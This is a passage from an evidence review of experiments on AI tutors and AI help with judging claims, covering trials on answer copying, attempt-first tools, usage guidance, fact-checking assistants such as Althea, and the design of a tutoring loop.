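The drop is strong evidence of harm, because the groups were assigned at random and everyone took the same exam. Maier and colleagues note that most practice conversations with the plain chatbot included at least one request for a solution, which fits the idea that students copied instead of practicing. The students didn't realize that they had learned less.

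It is harder to say what protected the tutor's users, because the tutor differed from the plain chatbot in two ways. It held back answers, and it had correct solutions to work from, without which a 2023 model often got mathematics problems wrong. Today's models make far fewer such mistakes. This should remove one disadvantage of a plain chatbot, but it won't stop students from copying answers and may encourage them to. The tutor prevented a loss but produced no gain on the exam, where its users did no better than the control group despite scoring more than twice as high in practice.

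Other experiments have had different results. In a 90-minute programming exercise, Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared students who used a hint-giving tutor, students who used unrestricted ChatGPT and students who had no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise, but neither gained significantly more knowledge than the group without AI, and there was no sign that the ChatGPT group learned less. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues report that Harvard students learned more physics from a purpose-built AI tutor than in an active-learning class, where students solve problems and discuss them instead of listening to a lecture. A well-designed tutor can therefore teach a good deal, at least when students use it for the lesson itself and not to get through homework faster.

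### Does it help to require an attempt first?

If the trouble is that students skip the practice, an obvious remedy is to make them try before they get help. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, studied two tools in a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. One was a chatbot that students could ask anything. The other accepted only a written proof attempt and returned comments on particular passages.

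The study's randomized and correlational parts support different conclusions. In the randomized part, Chen and colleagues gave 75 of the 153 students access to both tools after the first midterm and gave the other 78 access after the second. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher out of roughly 100, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged slightly lower (69.95 against 71.52), a difference that could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7, so they rule out a large benefit but not a moderate harm.

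This comparison can't separate the effects of the two tools, because students got them together. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after the second midterm, when everyone had access and chose freely. Each additional 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm. Students who used the tool that required an attempt scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

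These later figures are correlations. Students who were less confident at the start used both tools more. The analysis adjusts for confidence and for the previous exam, but it can't adjust for a student who fell behind after that exam, sent the chatbot a lot of worried questions and then did badly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their two estimates do not show that the tools have different effects, yet they recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor, which goes further than their evidence.

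Chen and colleagues' chat logs show how a restriction can fail. The chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before the student types anything, told it to ask guiding questions and avoid final answers. This made it closer to the hint-giving tutor in Turkey than to the plain chatbot, at least in design. But in one conversation, a student answered a guiding question with "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot supplied the step. The student then asked outright for the answer and got the next step. This is answer leakage, in which a tutor gives away what the student was meant to work out.

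Another conversation shows that asking a good question depends on diagnosing the student's mistake correctly. A student wanted to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks and had chosen three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each. This misses hands in which two or three of the other cards share a rank, such as a pair of sevens. The chatbot, which ran on a model from August 2024, suggested that the method counted some hands twice. The student had laid out the reasoning, as an attempt-first design requires, but the reply pointed away from the mistake.

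The best randomized evidence on restricting access seems to go against the attempt-first idea. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for a test that paid for good results. Some had only the textbook material, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some could use the tutor only after reading on their own for a while. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

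However, requiring students to attempt a task first differs from requiring them to read first. A student reading alone gets no help at the moment of confusion and produces nothing for the tutor to comment on, while one who has to write down a proof, or a reason for distrusting a website, gives the tutor something to respond to and can get help straight afterwards. Fischer and colleagues' result is a good argument against delaying help for its own sake. The case for requiring an attempt is plausible, but for now it rests on a correlation and on older research about practice and feedback. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the question by randomly assigning students to a chatbot that gives answers, a chatbot that gives only hints, or feedback on their attempts, all using the same model.

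### Giving students a tutor and showing them how to use it

In the fall of 2025, the University of Maryland tested its own AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Fifteen of 30 professors, chosen at random, added it to their courses (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials each instructor selected. Instructors could set it to explain things directly or to act as a tutor. The 2,379 students were taking courses ranging from English to biology.

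*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) compared sections of the same course and found final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Across all the courses the drop was 0.29, though that estimate is less certain statistically. Students in classes with the assistant also took part far less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes (a drop of 0.90), and the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to college. Homework scores did not rise, unlike in Turkey or at Carnegie Mellon.

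The students' requests seemed likely to lead to offloading. Of these, 73.8 percent were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3 percent were for practice or help preparing for tests, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work.

It is hard to blame the assistant, because only 15 percent of the students in the study used it, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. If those students account for the whole 0.37 standard deviation drop, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations each. Even if the 15 percent is a share of all students, including those in classes without the assistant, users would have lost about 1.2, enough to take someone from the middle of the class to near the bottom tenth. Both losses are too large to be believable as an effect of asking a chatbot some questions.

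Something else must have contributed. Instructors who had the assistant may have run their courses differently, for example by setting fewer online activities or answering fewer questions. Instructors also graded their own students instead of using a common exam, and with only 30 instructors, a few unusually strict graders in one group could shift the result. The trial is good evidence that adding an AI assistant to a course doesn't automatically help, but weak evidence that the assistant harmed the people who used it.

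The other study Barshay describes, also by Jing Liu, points the opposite way but isn't randomized. Six thousand middle schoolers in Arizona had access to Goblins, a website where teachers assign mathematics problems and an AI tutor helps with the steps. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who did less, but they may have been keener on mathematics. About half the students solved that many, a much higher rate of use than in Maryland, perhaps partly because teachers controlled the assignments.

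*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) separated access from use more cleanly. Gallegos built an assistant for a required econometrics course at a Chilean university from ten semesters of notes, problem sets and exams, then ran two consecutive randomized trials. In each, every student could use the assistant, but only some got three extra emails.

Before the midterm, the emails introduced the assistant and encouraged students to try it. The share of students who had used it rose by 11 percentage points, from about half. Midterm grades rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

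Before the final exam, a new random half of the students got emails about how to use the chatbot. The emails advised them to work through problems step by step, as they would with a tutor, and to verify answers. They also included ready-made prompts for generating practice questions and getting feedback. This time grades rose by 0.22 standard deviations, and the share who passed the exam rose from 65 percent to about 78 percent. Where Gallegos could separate the two parts of the exam, the gain came from the open-response questions, and there was no detectable gain on the multiple-choice questions. That makes sense if the emails led students to practice reasoning instead of looking things up.

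Such an effect from only three emails is a little suspicious. The share of students who said they mostly used the assistant as a tutor rose by only 10 percentage points, and it is hard to see how so small a shift could raise the whole group's average by 0.22. Some of the effect may have come from advice that is useful without any AI, such as testing yourself before an exam. The data are also compatible with effects from almost nothing to about 0.4. The contrast between the two trials is still informative, because nearly all the students (95 percent of those who didn't get the guidance) were already using some AI to study, so the emails changed how they used it more than whether they did.

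A smaller study found no such benefit. Christian Rojas and colleagues at UMass Amherst encouraged 29 economics students to use AI, gave them structured guidance, and required them to disclose their use. They barred 28 students in another section of the course from using it. The students with AI were more engaged and confident, but exam scores were the same. With fewer than 30 students in each group, a gain as large as the Chilean one would usually go undetected, so the study is very weak evidence against the Chilean result.

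### Showing students how much they have handed over

Maier and colleagues tried intervening while people worked, rather than by email beforehand. In August 2026 they had 704 British adults practice ten fraction arithmetic problems and then take an unaided test of six new ones. The assistant gave guidance by default, and the full answer only if a participant explicitly asked for it.

Some participants got a short message after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem, without telling them to use the assistant less. Psychologists call this metacognitive feedback, because it is about the learner's own thinking. Other participants got a points system that awarded 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked the assistant for nothing or only for guidance, 5 if they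 had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

| | Average score in practice | Practice problems on which participants asked for the full answer | Average score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 78% | 10% | 64% |

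Feedback made participants less likely to ask for full answers and improved their test scores. The two groups with feedback averaged between five and six percentage points more on the test than the two groups with AI but no feedback. This difference passes the usual threshold for significance only because Maier and colleagues tested only for an improvement, a choice they had registered before collecting the data, so the result needs to be replicated. Feedback also only brought participants back to the level of people who had practiced without AI.

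Feedback worked mainly by making people less likely to keep asking for full answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with feedback (38 percent) as without it (39 percent). But after asking for one, people asked again on the next problem 56 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without it.

The points didn't significantly change how often people asked for full answers, and the groups that got points had, if anything, lower test scores. The points did reduce overall use of the assistant, perhaps including some that was useful. A teacher who takes marks off for using AI may get a similar result.

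Access to the assistant alone did no significant harm here (62 percent against 65). Maier and colleagues suggest this is because participants had to ask for a complete answer, and fewer than 40 percent of the AI-only group ever did. Adults who learned fractions at school may also lose less from an hour of offloading than teenagers meeting a topic for the first time. Across all the groups with AI, people who offloaded more answers did worse on the test. But people who were less confident with fractions also offloaded more, so this correlation, like the one in Chen and colleagues' proof course, does not establish cause.

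### How far the evidence reaches

In November 2026 the AI Hub for Education, a Stanford research group, reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in schools. Only 52 of them could test cause and effect, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The previous edition of the review, in March, had only 20 such papers, according to AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). At that time there were no strong studies of students in American schools, and the November edition added five.

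Reviews that pool many results into one average report far more positive findings than the individual trials do, and they deserve less trust. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026), Barshay reports on an audit of 39 such reviews of AI in education. All of them found a benefit, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. The unanimous result is hard to reconcile with the individual trials, several of which found no benefit or a loss. The economist David Deming reached a more measured view after reading more than 75 studies, most of them randomized. He writes in *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026) that the few good studies available in January 2026 showed clearly that AI without guardrails harmed learning, and that the newer ones gave him some cause for optimism.

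The trials agree most on the danger of a tool that gives students complete answers whenever they want them. The trial in Turkey shows this most clearly, and Maier and colleagues' results suggest that even the small effort of having to ask may reduce the harm. Telling students how to use the tool and showing them how they have been using it each have support from only one randomized study, with a modest and uncertain effect. Correct solutions and hints from teachers probably help, but nobody has tested them separately from the rule against giving answers. Homework scores rose in Turkey and at Carnegie Mellon, but higher homework scores are almost no evidence that students have learned.

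Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, economics, programming and physics. The Maryland trial included English and other humanities courses, but it measured grades, which don't show whether students got better at weighing evidence. The danger of copying probably carries over, because students who copy get no practice at questioning sources. The remedies may not carry over so easily, because it is harder to say what counts as the answer. Maier and colleagues' software could detect that a reply gave away a solution partly by checking the numbers in it. But if a tutor mentions that I.H. admits to leaving out part of Smith's letter, that gives away the answer in a lesson on reading the preface and is useful background in a lesson on comparing Smith's two books. Software could not distinguish these cases by checking numbers.

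Of these studies, the closest to evidential reasoning is by Stadler and colleagues (2024), cited by Kontorovich and Wallach. University students researched a scientific question using either ChatGPT or an ordinary search engine, much as the SEEK Web Tutor's users had researched Mount St. Helens. The ChatGPT users found the work less demanding but gave weaker justifications for their conclusions, and those justifications are what a teacher of sourcing and corroboration cares about most. The study used an early chatbot and did not test whether the students would research their next question any worse.

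## Experiments in which AI helps people judge claims

The coursework trials mostly tested whether students could solve an equation or finish a proof. A smaller group of experiments comes closer to evidential reasoning. In these, an AI helped people decide whether to believe a claim, picture or argument. The systems differed mainly in how much of the decision they left to the person. One chatbot argued for the correct answer. Others gave no verdict (a stated conclusion about a claim, such as true, false or misleading) and instead offered questions, advice or evidence. Some people got only a claim and a web browser and did all the work themselves.

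Nearly all the participants were adults in online studies, so the results may not carry over to 15-year-olds in a classroom. Like a homework mark, accuracy measured with the AI present may also reflect the help people received rather than what they can do alone.

### Asking instead of telling

The idea that an AI should ask people questions instead of giving them answers is older than today's chatbots. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some got explanations from an AI that was always right, and others got the same kind of information as a question. If the statement were "Crime rose after the mayor took office, so the mayor's policies caused the rise," the explanation would be that something else may have caused it, and the question would be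 whether a rise after the election means that the policies were to blame.

People who got questions from the AI recognized flawed statements better than people who got explanations or no help. Anyone who accepted the explanations would have had a perfect score, so many people evidently didn't. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people want to check more sources before making up their minds, a good habit for anyone learning to weigh evidence.

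The experiment tested whether the questions helped people judge claims, not whether people learned from them, because the questions were in front of them as they judged. Logic is also a favorable case for questions, because a person can find the flaw in the argument about the mayor by thinking harder about the statement. Working out who pays for minimumwage.com takes information from outside its article.

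### A chatbot that argues for the right answer

Danry later helped run a longer experiment with a chatbot that told people a lot. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks as they judged news headlines with pictures, some real and some AI-generated. One real item showed the wreckage of T.W.A. Flight 800 in a hangar on Long Island, and one fake showed violent clashes in San Francisco over same-sex marriage.

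Everyone took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they first judged four items alone. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search Google, and had instructions to persuade. It agreed with participants who were right. When a participant was wrong, it acknowledged their reasoning, presented evidence and kept arguing for up to nine exchanges. Before the experiment, the researchers removed six items that the AI had misjudged, so it almost always argued for the truth.

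The AI argued well. People who started out wrong changed their minds in 81 percent of conversations with it, and people who started out right kept their answer in 99 percent. On average, accuracy was 21.3 percentage points higher after the conversation than before.

However, unaided accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a drop from before the study started, which isn't quite right. Rani and colleagues compared the end of the last session with the end of the first, by which time everyone had already talked to the chatbot.

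The scores at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because by then people had spent two weeks away from the study's chatbot. Compared with week 0, those scores were 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. Neither change was statistically significant, and the week 4 data are compatible with anything from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The study doesn't establish that the chatbot did lasting harm, but it makes a sizable lasting benefit look unlikely, even after two sessions with a chatbot that argued patiently and accurately.

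People may have done worse at the end of the sessions because they had come to lean on the chatbot, as Rani and colleagues suspect, or because they were tired or bored by the third 40-minute session. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no group that did the same tasks without AI. Almost all of the decline was on fake news, while accuracy on real news held steady. This could reflect a loss of vigilance, but the fakes in the last session may also have been harder, since the researchers spread their 49 items across the three sessions and each person judged only a handful at a time.

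Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks, so the results describe only the roughly two-thirds who finished and passed.

A person can hear good advice from a chatbot without practicing it. One participant said the chatbot stressed that people should check several sources but did the checking itself, "so I was fairly passive in this process". Another 18 participants began the study skeptical and ended it believing that the AI was teaching them, but the group's unaided scores showed no sign of improvement.

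To explore what might work better, Rani and colleagues had a language model sort the conversations by tactic, such as asking guiding questions, pointing to flaws in a picture or playing devil's advocate, and correlated each tactic with people's accuracy on fakes. Guiding questions went with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and higher accuracy on new items immediately afterwards (0.29). The researchers take this as a sign that questions slow people down but help them learn. In the MIT News article, Danry concludes that an AI that gives people answers is more likely to make them rely on it, while one that asks questions is better at teaching them to find the truth themselves.

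He may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence because it didn't assign anyone to a chatbot that mostly asked questions. The 0.29 correlation is barely statistically significant, and it is one of dozens, some of which would be significant by chance. The direction of cause is also doubtful. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before they talked to the chatbot in each session. Rani and colleagues read that as learning carried over from earlier sessions. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot was told to agree with people who were right and argue with people who were wrong, so it would have talked differently to good and bad judges.

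The test was also limited because each item was only a headline and a picture, with no author to look into. Participants were mostly practicing judging whether something looked fake, which the high school students who relied on a website's appearance were already doing.

### A copilot that would not answer

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that, unlike Rani and colleagues' persuader, coached people in finding the answer themselves and refused to give it. Its system prompt gave it the role of a digital literacy expert and drew on lateral reading and on SIFT, a checklist by the educator Mike Caulfield: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context.

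The 261 participants each answered one medical question by searching the web: whether antioxidants help women with fertility problems, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction (mechanically stretching the spine) helps with low back pain. According to the Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of medical trials, melatonin helps and the other two treatments don't. One group had an ordinary page of search results. Another had the same page with an AI summary on top, which the researchers had rigged to give the wrong answer. The third group had the rigged summary and the copilot, in a panel beside the results.

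| | Plain search | Wrong AI summary | Wrong AI summary and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one search result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Pages opened per participant | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The wrong summary clearly harmed performance. The copilot's effect is less certain. Its users did worse than people with plain search, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Bink and colleagues conclude that the copilot users' performance "matched baseline levels".

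People using plain search gave about two right answers for every wrong one, while copilot users gave about one. After adjusting for the topic and how familiar people were with it, Bink and colleagues estimated that the copilot halved the odds of a right answer. If the copilot made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about 4 percent of the time. Many studies would call that significant because the usual cutoff is 5 percent, but Bink and colleagues used 1.25 percent because they were testing four hypotheses, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Missing that stricter cutoff doesn't show that the copilot had no effect.

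The stricter cutoff is sensible, but missing it shows only that chance remains a possible explanation, not that the groups were the same. To show that they were effectively the same, researchers decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then check that the whole range of plausible values lies within that margin. Going by the published estimates, the plausible range here runs from odds a quarter as good as with plain search to odds about equal. An effect at the bottom of that range would be very harmful in a teaching tool.

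The more hopeful comparison is also uncertain. Copilot users did 9 points better than people who had only the wrong summary, so the coaching might have protected them somewhat. But by a rough calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in four. The copilot group's result falls between those of the other two groups, and the study is too small to show which of them it resembles.

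The browsing figures help explain what went wrong. Fewer than half of the copilot users opened any search results. Among all participants, those who opened at least one were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who opened none, though careful people may be more likely both to open results and to answer correctly. The planned test found no significant difference in pages viewed, but its averages leave out everyone who opened nothing. When everyone is counted, as in the last row of the table, copilot users opened fewer than half as many pages as people with plain search.

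Participants spent the time chatting with the copilot. Almost all of them used it, 92 percent before searching for anything, and conversations lasted three minutes on average in a study meant to take seven. The copilot couldn't see their searches or the pages they opened, so it could only talk about searching in general.

Some participants liked it, and one wrote that it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Others wanted an answer, including one who told the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". The complaint is fair, because telling people to look for trustworthy sources helps only if they can recognize one, and one participant took a secure (HTTPS) web address as a sign of trustworthiness.

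The search results also misled people. Bink and colleagues had a language model label the short extracts on the results pages, and extracts that answered only yes were twice as common as those that answered only no. When a participant's first click was on one of these two kinds, it was on a yes 97 percent of the time. On melatonin, where the correct answer is yes, 89 percent of participants answered correctly. On antioxidants and traction, where the correct answer is no, 42 percent and 33 percent did, both worse than chance. One participant saw no need to click because most of the websites said the treatment helped, but many websites can repeat the same mistake.

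Participants were paid £1 to spend a few minutes on questions they hadn't chosen. A student with a teacher nearby might put up with more questioning. Everyone who got the copilot also got the wrong summary, so its effect on an ordinary search is unknown. Participants weren't tested again later, so the experiment can't show whether those who felt that the copilot made them think searched any better the next day.

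### Guided exploration compared with doing it alone

The experiment that comes closest to testing what a tutor would need to do is *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026), a study of a fact-checking system of the same name. In it, 961 American adults judged claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. One true claim was that the language app Duolingo had apologized for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. One false claim was that the Obamas had sold a house on Martha's Vineyard to Les Wexner, a former client of Jeffrey Epstein.

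One group got Althea's verdict straight away, with a summary of the evidence and its sources. A second group explored the claim with Althea's guidance. They could press buttons to look into the claim's source, earlier fact-checks, the evidence, or the arguments on each side, and Althea prompted them for their view along the way. A third group read unrelated news, and a fourth searched the web on their own.

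About ten days later, the researchers invited everyone back to judge claims without Althea, including five that were new to all the participants. The new claims matter most to a teacher, because remembering earlier answers doesn't help with them.

| | Unrelated news | Althea's verdict | Guided exploration | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at the start | 219 | 218 | 203 | 321 |
| Correct right after the session | 59.1% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 73.2% |
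| Correct ten days later, same claims | 49.3% | 57.5% | 58.3% | – |
| Correct ten days later, new claims | 61.4% | 60.8% | 58.7% | 77.1% |
| Share who came back | 67.3% | 70.6% | 74.5% | 45.8% |

In the first session, Althea's users scored about 25 points higher than people who read unrelated news, whichever version they used. Ten days later, they were still 8 or 9 points ahead on the same claims. They had no advantage on the new claims, where people who had explored the evidence step by step did no better than people who had just read Althea's verdict.

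This null result is more informative than the one in Bink and colleagues' study. The researchers assigned these three groups at random and at the same time, and by a rough calculation, guided exploration is unlikely to have improved scores on new claims by more than about 5 points, compared with a gain of nearly 25 points while the system was available.

When Churina and colleagues later tested Althea on ten of the claims, it got all ten right, as ChatGPT did. The problem was therefore not that Althea gave wrong answers.

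Guided exploration may have taught so little partly because Althea made judgments for participants. In one conversation, a participant asked where the Duolingo claim had been published. Althea described a social media post whose author's credentials couldn't be verified, and asked what the participant thought of it. The participant replied that the source might not be very credible because it was from social media. Althea thanked them and gave its own decision, "Not Enough Evidence". When the participant asked about fact-checks, Althea gave them a link to a Snopes article and the rating "true".

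So the guided version withheld the final verdict, but it found and summarized the sources and gave many smaller verdicts, leaving participants mainly to agree. Early in their paper, Churina and colleagues say it provides no verdict, but they later count its users among those who received one after reviewing the evidence.

The participant also got no useful feedback. Distrusting anything from social media is the kind of blunt rule that teachers of lateral reading try to replace. If Duolingo posted an apology on its own account, that post is about the best possible evidence that it apologized, and a teacher could have pointed this out. Althea instead responded with its own reading of the claim, much as the pop-ups in the SEEK Web Tutor had collected students' reasons without giving feedback on them.

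Another participant, a woman over 65, tried to find out who owned the trust behind the sale of the Martha's Vineyard house. A fact-checker would do the same, but Althea "directed" her "back to the original question".

The sessions were also short (median 14 minutes). People who explored the claims used more of the available strategies than people who got a verdict, but using more of them did not predict higher scores ten days later. That isn't surprising, because pressing a button marked "Source" gives people little practice at evaluating sources themselves.

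### How much to make of the people who searched alone

The people who searched on their own scored 77.1 percent on the new claims, about 16 points more than any other group. Churina and colleagues conclude that unaided practice is a stronger candidate for lasting improvement than either version of Althea. Psychologists have good reasons to expect such a result, since practice that feels harder often teaches more. Participants rated this group's follow-up session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session got at least 4.4.

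Still, the result has several problems that together are serious. The researchers did not randomly assign people to search alone. They added this group in a second phase, after running the first three, so its members may differ from the others in ways that a comparison of age, education and politics wouldn't reveal. Some of the claims were also recent rumors, and more people may have heard that they were false by the second phase.

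Fewer than half of the group came back, compared with roughly 70 percent of the others. If the people who did badly were the ones who stayed away, the average of those who returned is too high. Churina and colleagues tested this worst case by removing the group's best scorers from those who returned until they had offset the assumed extra dropout among low scorers. The average then fell to between 63 and 67 percent, depending on the comparison group, which was still a few points ahead but no longer a statistically significant difference. This test is harsh because it discards a third of the data. A gentler check found that people who returned had scored only slightly better in the first session than people who didn't (75.8 percent against 71.0), a gap that could be chance.

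The size of the gain is also hard to explain. In the first session, with the whole web available, the people who later returned got 75.8 percent right. Ten days later, on claims they had never seen and supposedly without any tools, they got 77.1 percent. Without a search engine, people can't read laterally and have only their background knowledge and their sense of what is plausible, which 15 minutes of practice seems unlikely to improve by 16 points. Some of them may have opened another tab and searched the web, as the study had asked them to do the first time. The researchers didn't record which sources this group used.

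No one taught the group a method, either. The paper describes them as following Althea's fact-checking steps on their own, but the on-screen instructions were to use "any websites, tools, or strategies you would normally use", which for some may well have meant a chatbot. The result is therefore at most evidence about practice, not about the value of a few search tips.

Practice without guidance can also go wrong. Churina and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature* study by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, which found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. The teenagers in the Stanford survey also had internet access, but almost none of them traced the ballot-stuffing video to Russia.

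The most cautious interpretation is that neither version of Althea taught people anything measurable about judging new claims, but that searching alone may have. A new experiment could settle whether searching alone helps by randomly assigning all participants to groups at the same time and recording what they do during the final test.

### A Socratic tutor for bad arguments

Questions might work better when they come from a system designed to teach. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LFTutor, a tutor that discusses flawed arguments from American presidential debates. A logical fallacy is persuasive but faulty reasoning, such as attacking the person who makes an argument instead of the argument.

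In one example, a speaker claims that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in scandals. The student defends the claim. The tutor looks for what is missing from the defense, which might be evidence or the unstated assumption that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. Then it asks about that part or argues against it.

Shi and colleagues compared LFTutor with a plain version of GPT-4o instructed to play an educator. They generated a thousand conversations with each, using a language model as the student, and had another model check them for eight common faults. On average, LFTutor avoided these faults in 84.5 percent of conversations and the plain model in 31.2 percent. One of the largest differences was in whether the tutor held its ground when the student pushed back, which it needs to do to teach people to question an argument. LFTutor did so in 87.9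 percent of conversations and the plain model in 8.7 percent.

Twenty people then debated with both tutors and rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.35 for the plain model. But nobody tested whether they could recognize a fallacy in a new text afterwards. Students' impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. The Turkish students didn't notice that they had learned less from the plain chatbot, and participants believed that Rani and colleagues' persuader was teaching them.

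LFTutor also withholds less of its own view than its questions suggest. It starts from the position that the text is flawed and tries to persuade the student of this. That is reasonable when the flaw is clear, but it would be a bad model for a lesson on whether Pocahontas saved John Smith, where a student who argues well for the less popular view should be able to get the tutor to change its position.

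### What holding back the verdict achieves

These systems withheld different things from their users. Bink and colleagues' copilot withheld both the answer and the evidence, and most people stopped looking for either. Althea's guided version supplied the evidence and withheld only the last step. LFTutor keeps its conclusion but makes the student argue against it. "Doesn't give the answer" describes all three, so that phrase alone is a poor description of a teaching method.

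If an AI withholds its verdict, people can't copy it, but they can still avoid the rest of the work. They can let the AI search, choose sources and weigh them against one another, then type only the final judgment themselves, which is roughly what Althea's users did. They can also give up, or spend their effort on the conversation instead of the evidence.

How much accuracy people lose when an AI withholds its verdict depends on what it gives them instead. Althea's guided users were as accurate as those who got the verdict, because the system still did most of the work of evaluating the claims. Copilot users may well have been less accurate than people using plain search. Losing accuracy isn't worthwhile for someone who only needs to know whether melatonin works, though it could be for a student if, and only if, the extra effort builds skill. No experiment with a chatbot that withholds verdicts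 has yet shown that it does.

Churina and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the help that most improves accuracy now is the least likely to leave people able to manage without it. Their results and those of Rani and colleagues fit that description, but the trade-off doesn't always hold. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which the AI stated its view and explained how its reasoning differed from the answer a person would probably have given. People who got these explanations improved their own decision-making more than people who got ordinary ones, with no loss of accuracy. The experiment tested decision-making with AI support, not checking sources, so it shows only that the trade-off can be avoided in at least one setting.

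In Sanchez and colleagues' training with websites about the Atkins diet, students ranked the sites themselves before seeing the experts' rankings. Nobody has yet tried this with a chatbot in an experiment where one group judges a source and then sees how its reasons differ from an expert's, while another group never sees the expert's view.

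## What the tutor should do, turn by turn

A tutor that worked like the Atkins diet lesson would ask for the student's judgment before offering its own. It would then work out what was wrong with the reasoning, give enough help to fix it, and check on the next document whether the student still needed that help. Good human tutors do much of this by habit. Chatbots don't, because developers train them by default "to be helpful assistants that can do the work for the user", according to Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, quoted in *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026).

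### The loop

Before the tutor says anything about John Smith's two books, the student writes whether they think Pocahontas saved him and why. The tutor needs the student's reason, even a bad one, to work out which skill is missing.

*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) proposes an untested design for the next step where questions have right answers. The tutor would use knowledge tracing, a technique from older tutoring software that estimates from a student's past answers how likely they are to have mastered each skill. If the estimate is high, a wrong answer is probably a slip, so the tutor can say that the student is close and ask what they would change. If it is low, the tutor asks how the student got the answer. Depending on how much is missing, it then gives either a hint or a complete worked example followed by a similar problem.

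The Pocahontas question has no answer key, so a tutor would have to diagnose the student's reasons. A student who believes the rescue happened "because it says so in the book" hasn't sourced the book. One who argues that both accounts mention the feast, so the rest must be true too, is using one of Smith's accounts to corroborate the other. One who calls Smith a liar because anybody would mention nearly dying hasn't considered what he wanted from his readers in 1608, which is a failure of contextualization. A student who asks why Smith would have changed his story, but doesn't know that Pocahontas visited England, is reasoning well and needs to be told about the visit.

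A language model can easily get this diagnosis wrong. Vanacore and colleagues cite evidence that current AI tutors have trouble inferring what students know, both at the start of a session and later on. The tutor can avoid guessing by asking "What in the text made you think so?", which takes one exchange.

After each move, the tutor has to check the student's reply, and a correct reply isn't always evidence of understanding. In *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively*, Stilerman, Nelson and colleagues (2026) publish real conversations with BungoBot, a tutor they built for Stanford graduate students reading old Japanese texts. When BungoBot asked what kind of phrase a group of words was, one student typed "speech, thought bubble, or name??" BungoBot confirmed that it was a name and moved on, even though the student had offered three guesses and let the tutor pick.

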